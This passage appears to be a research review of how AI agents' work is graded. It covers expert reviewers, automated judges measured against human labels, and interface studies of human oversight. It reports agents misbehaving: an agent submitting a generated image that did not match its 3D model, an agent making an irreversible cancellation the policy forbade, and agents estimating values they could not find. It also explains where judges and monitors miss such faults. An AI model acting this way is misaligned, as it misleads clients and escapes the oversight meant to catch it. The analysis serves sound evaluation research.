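Two experts score 0 for agreement if they choose opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one of them declares a tie. Average agreement was 70.8 per cent between experts and 65.7 per cent between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

The automated grader came within five points of the experts' rate of agreement with one another, but that rate was itself modest. Two people choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would score 56 per cent on this measure. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 products that had lost to a professional's, about 23 per cent of the new ratings put the model's product ahead. As with METR's human baseline, one expert's rejection was weak evidence that another would reject the same work.

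The second experts also rated how serious the failures were. They judged about 29 per cent of them unfit for use, including roughly 3 per cent that would be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. The most common rating was acceptable but worse than the professional's work. A plain win rate counts all these failures equally as losses.

The automated grader agreed less with experts on the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, for reasons such as having no internet access or handling sound poorly. The 65.7 per cent figure therefore covers only the tasks it could grade reliably.

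In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation and product design. They first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. Instead, three evaluators compared each agent's product with a paid freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The majority verdict counted.

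The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to this standard. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but nearly every product failed, so much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. If individual evaluators accepted 5 per cent of products, chance agreement would be 90.5 per cent and kappa only about 0.41. When evaluators compared two agents' products and chose a winner or a tie, they agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. They seldom chose opposite winners, and in most disagreements one evaluator called a tie while the other picked a winner.

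A program could easily check for some of the reasons for rejection, such as corrupted files, which affected about 18 per cent of products, or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. It would have more trouble detecting a house whose appearance changes between views, or a floor plan that does not match the client's sketch. The most common reason for rejection was poor quality, which affected 46 per cent of products.

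The Center for AI Safety's later paper, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that the best completion rate had risen to 15.8 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The Center's researchers tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge that opens both products in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. They set its threshold to match the human acceptance rate of 3.3 per cent on four earlier agents, then applied the judge to two newer models.

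| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge lacked the same computer skills as the agents it graded. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to discover the mismatch.

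The agents' revision process may have made the problem worse. A second agent criticised each product, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. This removes faults that an AI critic detects, so the remaining faults may be ones that an AI judge also tends to miss.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) applied the standards they expect of colleagues. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. The score measures performance against a rubric, not the share of products that were ready to use.

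Experts who grade a finished product still don't assess the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained. The experts therefore had little opportunity to judge how an agent handles a client who changes the brief halfway through or has not yet worked out what to ask for.

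### Turning maintainers' standards into checks

The coding company Cognition has tried to write down maintainers' standards so that a program can grade patches by them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Each maintainer turned the requirements for merging a patch into separate criteria, and the type of grader depends on the requirement.

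| Requirement | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Tests written for the task; on complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the function names in the patch |
| It breaks nothing and follows the build and style rules | Commands that must run without an error |
| The agent has written useful tests | The agent's tests must fail on the original, faulty code |
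| It changes only what is necessary | Limits on the files and number of lines, sometimes with a language model checking the location of a change |
| It is readable and fits the project | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

Maintainers mark a criterion as a *blocker* if they would refuse to merge a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

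In one task, the agent had to create a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users see the same message either way, but if a developer later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The patch scored zero because the maintainer had made correct use of the helper a blocking requirement.

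The task writers also tried to break their own criteria. They acted as lazy programmers and tried to get a wrong solution accepted, then wrote an unusual but valid solution to see whether the grader would reject it. Lu and colleagues at Cognition report 81 per cent fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro in their analysis of agents' runs. They apply this figure to false passes alone in one place and to all misclassifications in another, so it is unclear how much the rate of false fails improved.

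Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps the method and has 43 per cent more blocking criteria. It emphasises thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a developer could infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a closely related part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent on the previous version. The tasks also became larger, so stricter criteria may explain only some of the drop.

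Cognition also treated merged code as an imperfect standard. After people and automated tools had checked the tasks, the reference solution in 80 per cent of them differed from the code the project had merged. In one case, an agent found a security flaw in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a human review. Some of the merged patches that METR's maintainers rejected may also have had real faults. If so, normalising by 68 per cent overcorrects.

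### How much better tests and rubrics can absorb

The experts in these audits worked out unstated requirements, opened products in the software a client would use, and questioned the tests as well as the work. They also decided which faults were serious enough to matter. For some faults, people need to do this only once, because the discovery can become a test or a criterion.

Running all of a project's existing tests would probably catch only a small part of what maintainers object to in patches that pass SWE-bench, which runs only the test files that the original patch modified. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, a newsletter article, cites a study from ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference, in which 7.2 to 8.4 per cent of the patches that the benchmark accepted failed the developers' complete set of tests. METR's normalised averages imply that maintainers would reject about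 42 per cent of the patches that pass. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough.

New checks work well for a fault that experts can describe precisely. Patwardhan and colleagues found black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced. They told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, and the squares disappeared. The same instructions reduced serious formatting errors in slide presentations only from 86 to 64 per cent. Good slide layout is harder to specify because it depends on what is on the slide.

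FrontierCode goes further, since its criteria cover design and readability as well as function. Once a maintainer has written the criteria, the grader can apply them consistently to thousands of patches. But they still reflect the judgement of particular people. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch with the divided warning message and asked for a correction later. Such disagreements are likely to be common, since METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Because the rubric is fixed before grading, the score doesn't reflect the views of maintainers who disagree with it.

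Rubrics are least able to replace experts when the work being graded keeps changing. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index agreed with human reviewers on older agents' work but not on newer agents' work, even though the projects and the human standard were the same. The newer work looked better, and the threshold that suited the older work no longer separated good from bad. Designers can recalibrate a judge, but they need new human verdicts to know when that is necessary and to do it.

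METR's design could test how well FrontierCode captures maintainers' judgement. Maintainers who had not written the criteria would review a mixture of agent patches that passed the blockers, agent patches that failed them and human patches, without knowing which was which. If they accepted the passing agent patches about as often as the human ones, and rejected most of the failing ones, the criteria would include most of what those reviewers look for. Researchers would need to repeat the test as agents improve, since new agents may make mistakes that the criteria do not cover.

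## Tests of automated judges against human labels

The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index overstated the success of newer models, and its designers discovered this only because people had graded the same products. Researchers also test judges of agent runs against human labels. They give a judge runs that people have labelled, withhold the labels, and count how often its verdicts differ from them.

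### AgentRewardBench

In April 2025, Lù and colleagues published AgentRewardBench, the first large test of this kind for web agents. AgentRewardBench compared 12 automated judges with the reviewers' labels for 1,302 runs. No judge reached a precision of 70 per cent, so more than three in ten of the runs that each judge passed were ones the reviewers had labelled failures. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a short prompt, had a precision of 69.8 per cent and passed 83.1 per cent of the successful runs. The benchmarks' own programmatic checks were more precise, at 83.8 per cent, but passed only 55.9 per cent of the successful runs.

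Precision was low partly because only 356 of the agents' 1,302 runs (27 per cent) succeeded. At that success rate, GPT-4o's figures imply that it passed about 14 per cent of the failed runs. If half of the runs had succeeded, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 86 per cent. The 70 per cent ceiling therefore reflects the low success rate of early 2025 agents as much as the judges' errors.

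The errors were still large enough to change which agent looked better. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, reviewers passed 42.3 per cent of GPT-4o's runs and 33.3 per cent of those by Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model. The GPT-4o judge was too lenient, passing 50.0 per cent of GPT-4o's runs and 52.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's. The programmatic checks were too strict, passing 25.6 and 29.5 per cent respectively. Both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, the reverse of the reviewers' ranking.

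### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published the Universal Verifier a year later. It divides the grading of a run among many calls to a language model:

1. A model writes the rubric from the user's instruction alone. The model marks any criterion that applies only under some condition, and a second call checks whether the criteria depend on one another.
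2. A model scores the rubric from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the system keeps the highest-rated few for every criterion. If two screenshots tie, it keeps the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.
4. A model extracts evidence from the selected screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply, and scores the rubric again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts. A difference between the two scores can expose a claim that the agent made up.
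5. A further call looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate, such as the protection plan in the kettle run, and deducts points for them. This completes the process score.
6. A separate call decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and another classifies any failures and locates the steps at which they occurred.

A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls.

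The dependency check keeps an agent from losing points repeatedly for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but it lost none on the next criterion because it reported the net worth of the person it had chosen.

The verifier also has rules for missing evidence. An agent may report that a business doesn't offer online booking if it has visited all the relevant pages of the business's website and found no booking form. But an agent fails if it names the top ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions.

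### How accurate the verifier is

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge on two sets of runs by Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and the outside reviewers described earlier labelled 106. The table gives the results for outcome.

| Judge | In-house: kappa | False pass | False fail | Outside: kappa | False pass | False fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
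| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Its agreement with people (kappa 0.58) was slightly higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other (0.53 to 0.57), so Rosset and colleagues conclude that it matches human judgement about as well as another person would.

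That conclusion depends on the 0.58, which comes from labels the reviewers gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. Against their earlier, independent labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the reviewers themselves. The verifier rejected 62 per cent of the runs they had initially passed. Some of those runs contained faults the reviewers had missed, so 0.39 may understate its accuracy. But a comparison with human agreement requires labels that the verifier has not influenced. The later labels may also have disadvantaged the two older judges.

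The in-house results have a different weakness, because Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on the same 140 runs they used to develop it. The low false pass rate is the more reliable finding, because it was 5 per cent even against the outside reviewers' independent labels.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design, because the older judges improved only modestly when given GPT-5.2. But the model matters too. When the verifier used GPT-4o throughout, its kappa on the in-house runs was 0.53, well above the 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge with the same model. However, the verifier's false pass rate was 36 per cent, so the design alone did not prevent bad runs from passing.

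A more complicated judge isn't always more accurate. Wang and colleagues gave a model the instruction, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots in a single prompt. With Gemini 3 Flash, this simple judge matched 90.9 per cent of the human labels for phone runs. No purpose-built method in their main comparison was significantly more accurate with any of the five models they tried. WebJudge used 20 times as many tokens and scored 3.1 percentage points lower. Wang and colleagues didn't test the Universal Verifier, so there is still no direct comparison with it.

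The judge's 90.9 per cent agreement with the final label is not directly comparable with the 88.4 per cent agreement between reviewers, because the second figure compares two individuals, either of whom could be wrong. If reviewers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 88.4 per cent agreement would mean that each was right about 94 per cent of the time.

Whether a false-fail rate of a third is acceptable depends on what the judge is used for. When a developer selects runs for training, losing good examples does less harm than including bad ones. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with each of two judges that were equally accurate, at 88.8 per cent, but differed in precision. The agent's best success rate was 42.6 per cent with the more precise judge and 39.9 per cent with the other. This difference is only suggestive, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the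 end of training.

For a published success rate, false fails matter as much as false passes. On the WebVoyager benchmark, WebVoyager's own judge passed 90.6 per cent of GPT-5's runs, and the Universal Verifier passed 71.0 per cent. Given the error rates in the table, the true success rate probably lies between these two figures.

### Designing a judge automatically

Rosset designed the verifier by hand, writing and revising about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Over three weeks and 32 experiments, its agreement with the in-house labels (kappa) rose from near zero to about 0.7. Better rubrics accounted for roughly half the gain.

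Rosset and colleagues then gave the same job to an automated researcher, the coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. In one condition, they deleted all the prompts and asked it to write new ones. It worked for about a day, and kappa levelled off at around 0.55. When it started from Rosset's best version instead, it surpassed Rosset's highest kappa.

In the first condition, the automated researcher still had Rosset's code and design principles, so it did not start from scratch. But it lacked Rosset's habit of drawing general lessons from individual errors. For example, when Rosset noticed that the verifier was marking runs as failures over trifles, such as an unproven remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, Rosset added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. The automated researcher mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to suit single cases.

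Its most useful change to Rosset's version was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. The judge now had to name a specific critical problem before failing a run that had earned at least 95 per cent of the points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across reruns of identical prompts. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, so a newer one might do better from blank prompts.

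Automation took over part of the design work, but human labels remained the standard for judging the result. Both the person and the automated researcher chose their changes by measuring agreement with those labels.

### A consistent judge that misses forbidden actions

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database but must follow a written policy. The study covers 2,160 runs of 90 airline and retail tasks.

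In one run, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the policy does not allow it. The benchmark's programmatic check fails the run because the final database differs from the correct one. The automated judge reads a polite conversation in which the customer got what they wanted, and passes the run.

This judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it graded a run twice, but it matched the benchmark's check on only 56.2 per cent of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed. The judge repeated its mistakes when it graded a run again, so random variation cannot be the main explanation and repeat grading would not have helped.

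To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict. They answered three questions about each run, and their agreement varied widely:

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the task correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 65.0% | 0.32 |
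| The policy question again, after a discussion | 74.2% | 0.31 |

In the discussion, the annotators agreed to judge compliance by the final state, so a mistake the agent had corrected would not count against it. Raw agreement then rose, but kappa did not, because both annotators now marked most runs as compliant.

Their settled labels include 11 runs in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The original judge, which saw shortened transcripts, passed all 11. When Im gave it the full transcripts, it still passed ten, and when the prompt also included the policy, it passed all 11. Im compared the judge with stronger models and with a simple rule that fails a run if the agent changed the database when the task required no change, or left it alone when the task required one.

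| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Wrong decisions about changes caught, of 53 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own check | 0 | 40 | 9 |

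The rule was bound to catch all 11 runs. Im counted a run among them only if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the benchmark did not expect, and the rule tests for exactly such changes. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught fewer than half of them. In most of the runs it missed, the agent needed to change the database but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

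The rule also relies on the benchmark's answers to determine whether each task requires a change, and a deployed service has no such answers. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change. That would work for questions about baggage limits, which should never lead to one, but not for cancellations, which the policy allows for some reservations and forbids for others.

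The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker GPT-4.1 models, but it made the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. On whether runs complied with the policy, no judge did better than a grader that called every run compliant, which would have matched 68.8 per cent of the final labels after weighting to represent all 2,160 runs. The annotators also had trouble agreeing on this question, so the low scores may reflect an unclear standard as well as poor judging.

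### What makes a run easy to grade

Automated judges do best on tasks that leave them little to decide. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested graders on 153 data-analysis tasks, each with one correct number. GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, found the agent's answer in its output and compared it with the correct one, allowing a 3 per cent difference. A stricter program searched the output for the correct number. Together, the two graders accepted 70 of the 72 correct answers and none of the 81 incorrect ones.

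The judge's main difficulty was finding the agent's answer among code, tables and suggestions for further work. It was given the correct answer, so it didn't need to solve the problem or decide what the user would accept. When the agent's answer was missing or ambiguous, Zheng and Hsu asked the agent to reply with only a number. Without these reminders, the same judge would have recognised only 25 of the 72 correct answers.

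One person assigned all the human labels, using the same 3 per cent tolerance as the grader and with access to its verdicts. There were no false passes in 81 attempts, but the underlying rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

Judges do worse when they have no correct answer to compare with and the evidence may be anywhere in a long trace. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from recordings of people working in desktop applications. The recordings had a median length of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the instructions within a pair, so that competent work no longer matched the request.

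On the harder part of this test, the best judge was GPT-5.5 working through the coding tool Codex, which let it open screenshots as needed. It accepted 71.8 per cent of the matching recordings and rejected 90.0 per cent of the mismatched ones, for an average of 80.9 per cent. On the easier part, it averaged 92.6 per cent.

The errors that remained were often small departures from the instruction in otherwise convincing work. In one recording, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it as requested. In another, a project update went to a channel for all staff, which the instruction had not asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the second recording, and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

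In AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues also asked judges to name the type of mistake. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 77.7 per cent of the cases in which the recording missed the main goal, but only 24.1 per cent of the harmful side effects. A judge could reject a recording and still give the wrong reason, and GPT-5.5 must often have done so, given how many mismatches it rejected. It therefore did not necessarily pass the side effects it failed to identify.

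### Errors in the reference labels

Most of the labels in AgentRewardBench depend on one reviewer, because Lù and colleagues had a second person label only GPT-4o's runs on WebArena.

Rosset and colleagues had an expert reread 30 of the benchmark's successes, and the expert rejected eight. The sample is small, so this result gives only a rough idea of how many of the success labels another reviewer would overturn. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rejection rate is about 14 to 44 per cent.

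Disagreement this large would distort a test of an automated judge, whether it came from missed evidence or a stricter standard. A judge that always agreed with the expert would fail 27 per cent of the runs in that sample, and a researcher using the original labels would count every one as a false fail. Labels that are too generous also hide a careless judge's false passes, because the runs it wrongly passes are labelled as passes too.

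Selecting difficult runs can increase the share of wrong labels in a test. In AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues put an item in the harder part of the test if three models often disagreed with its label. Models also disagree with wrong labels, so this method tends to collect labelling mistakes along with difficult items. The researchers had already removed 327 of the 850 matching recordings because reviewers could not resolve their doubts about them. They did not measure agreement between independent reviewers, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes remain.

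Im repeated the analysis using only the labels on which both annotators had independently agreed. The judge and the version with the policy still passed all ten remaining forbidden changes, so the result does not depend on how the annotators settled their disagreements.

### Errors that better evidence can correct

Some judges fail because their input leaves out evidence they need. In AgentRewardBench, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. A judge without screenshots accepted this, since nothing in its prompt contradicted the agent. In AgentHorizon, a judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot scored 49.1 per cent, no better than chance.

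Wang and colleagues improved the accuracy of their simple judge by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points by giving it up to 48 screenshots instead of one. The extra screenshots help when the agent completes the task and then moves to another screen. To check a change that never appears on screen, such as a setting that takes effect in the background, a grader has to query the application itself.

Adding evidence can make a judge worse. Lù and colleagues found that a judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5 per cent when given the final screenshot, but 62.1 per cent when given the accessibility tree as well. Tools have mixed effects. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6 to 80.9 per cent when it could inspect the recording through Codex instead of receiving everything at once. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6 to 70.4 per cent when it used a similar tool.

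Missing evidence can also cause false fails. Im tested a safeguard that reviewed each database change before the agent could make it. To save space, the safeguard kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status began at character 950, so the safeguard rejected a legitimate change five times because it had no proof that the order was still pending. A stronger model would have had the same problem. Im later found that the human annotators' material was cut off in a similar way and fixed it before they started.

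### Errors that a rule can correct

Other judges have the evidence but don't check it against the whole request. In one AgentRewardBench run, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. A criterion that requires an order confirmation would catch this error.

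Wang and colleagues studied 78 agent runs on phones that at least four of five judging methods misjudged when using Qwen2.5-VL. In 27 of these, the judges overlooked a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park. In another 27, they accepted a partly finished task as complete. A rubric that lists each condition separately gives the judge less opportunity to overlook one.

Such rules need to be specific. GPT-5.6 Sol became far too strict when Im gave it an entire policy. Im proposes turning each clause into a condition that a program can test against individual events in the trace. For example, a program could check the fare type and the time of booking to decide whether a cancellation was allowed. This would also remove the need for the benchmark's answers, at least for clauses that depend on recorded facts.

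New rules can also have unwanted effects. The automated researcher that worked on the Universal Verifier withdrew several of its changes because they increased false passes. Developers therefore need to test each new rule on a full set of labelled runs, including those the judge already graded correctly.

### Errors that still need a person

A person is still needed to decide what the standard should be. In one of Zheng and Hsu's tasks, the agent reported a p-value of 0.006 from a one-sided statistical test, but the correct answer was 0.012, from a two-sided test. The grader correctly detected that the numbers differed. Someone who understands the analysis has to decide whether the one-sided test was a mistake or a defensible choice.

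A person also has to decide how much a departure from the instruction matters. In an AgentHorizon recording, Claude Opus 4.7 objected that a copy of a software project was in the program's default folder instead of the one the user had named. The reference label counts the recording as a success, but a user who keeps other files in the named folder might agree with the objection. More screenshots will not settle such a question, but once a person has settled it, a developer can add the answer to the rubric.

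People are also needed to find the errors that judges share. Asking the same judge twice reveals little, because it usually repeats its verdict; on tau2-bench, self-agreement was 98.2 per cent. A second model is more useful because it tends to make different mistakes. When Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with GPT-5-mini, they found 48 runs that most of the methods got wrong, and only 22 of these were among the 78 they had found with Qwen. A developer could send a reviewer the runs on which two models disagree. But in the 22 shared cases both models usually gave the same wrong verdict, and 17 of those were false passes. Reviewers also have to read some of the runs on which the judges agree to find errors like these.

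## Experiments on how the trace is displayed

Reviewers can correct an automated judge only if they notice errors it missed. Several research groups have tested whether a better display of the trace helps them do this. The experiments measure how fast people reach an answer, how often the answer is right, and how confident they are in it. A display can improve one of these without improving the others.

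The most detailed evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. Each study used Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. It shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots that the user can open from the text.

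### Errors that people missed in the full log

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a basket, save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website to a file, and calculate how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the person and the agent.

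Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. In six aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, the most common fault in that task. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such defaults as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so ten out of twelve is a lenient count.

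The errors in the other tasks were just as small. One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order and believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent did not scroll down to the site's appetiser section, even though its heading was visible on the page.

Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and many concentrated on the final answer. But everyone used the same display, so the study can't show whether a different one would have helped them find more errors. Some participants also noticed faults but accepted them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway, while another considered five of the six recipes good enough. Several changed their goals after seeing partial results, which is similar to the criteria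 drift that Shankar and colleagues described.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The *specification* listed the task's requirements as a checklist, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace remained available beside all three.

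Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They could also say that they did not have enough information, which the researchers counted as the correct response for some tasks.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on wrong answers | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right verdicts on correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
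| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Average preference rank, with 1 the best of 4 | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The accuracy figures cannot show which display is best, because each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer. The flowchart's 39 per cent is based on two errors and the specification's 65 per cent on two different ones. If the flowchart's errors were harder to spot, it could have scored lowest even if it was the best display. Testing more people on the same tasks would not have fixed this, and the researchers needed to rotate the tasks so that every error appeared in every display.

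The times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation. People spent over two minutes longer on a task with the specification than with either alternative. They also went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. The extra reading may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

Participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had followed a sensible process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." This is a form of overreliance, and a flowchart may encourage it because a box labelled "compare ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent read the correct price or the one beside it.

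Reading the agent's process can still help reviewers find errors. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether the writer of a review had a child. A missing step is good evidence of a fault, but a trace that includes every step may still contain mistakes. Other participants trusted a wrong answer because the display contained evidence for it, and some did not open all the screenshots cited for a single point.

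### A checklist linked to the trace

The third study compared Magentic-UI's ordinary display with a new one based on the specification. The 12 participants, all new to the project, each judged four finished runs with each display, and two of every four runs had wrong answers. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared in each, which removed the main weakness of the second study. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

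In the new display, selecting a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both. A requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The researchers assigned these marks by hand but based them on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a green check mark. The marks therefore repeated the agent's claims but looked like an independent check.

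The table gives the results with effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
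| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, errors found | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence, errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, correct answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

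The rise in accuracy amounts to two more right verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one, and that they caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with each display.

When participants found an error, they took about 41 seconds (15 per cent) less to find it with the new display. The confidence interval includes zero, so the display could have no effect or slow them slightly.

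More worryingly, low confidence no longer signalled a mistaken approval with the new display. When participants accepted an answer in the ordinary display, their confidence averaged 5.05 if it was correct and 3.64 if it was wrong. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so a team would have gained little by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer.

That finding is tentative. It rests on 11 missed errors with each display, and the calculation treats them as independent although one person could have missed several. The interval only just excludes zero, and this was the largest of several differences compared. The finding justifies measuring confidence in later experiments, but it doesn't reliably show how much false confidence a checklist creates.

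Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that incorrect green check marks contributed. They cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the highlights, links and assumptions, because the new display introduced them all together. Other experiments that show reviewers a machine's verdict test a similar influence more directly. The researchers also note that many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays.

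The sample was too small to rule out a useful improvement in error detection. With 24 wrong answers per display, the result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction, even if every judgement is independent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 54 to 64 per cent, researchers would need roughly 375 judgements of wrong answers per display, or nearly 190 people if each person judged two wrong answers with each display. A study with 12 people is better suited to finding out what kinds of errors reviewers miss and why.

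### Faster answers to narrower questions

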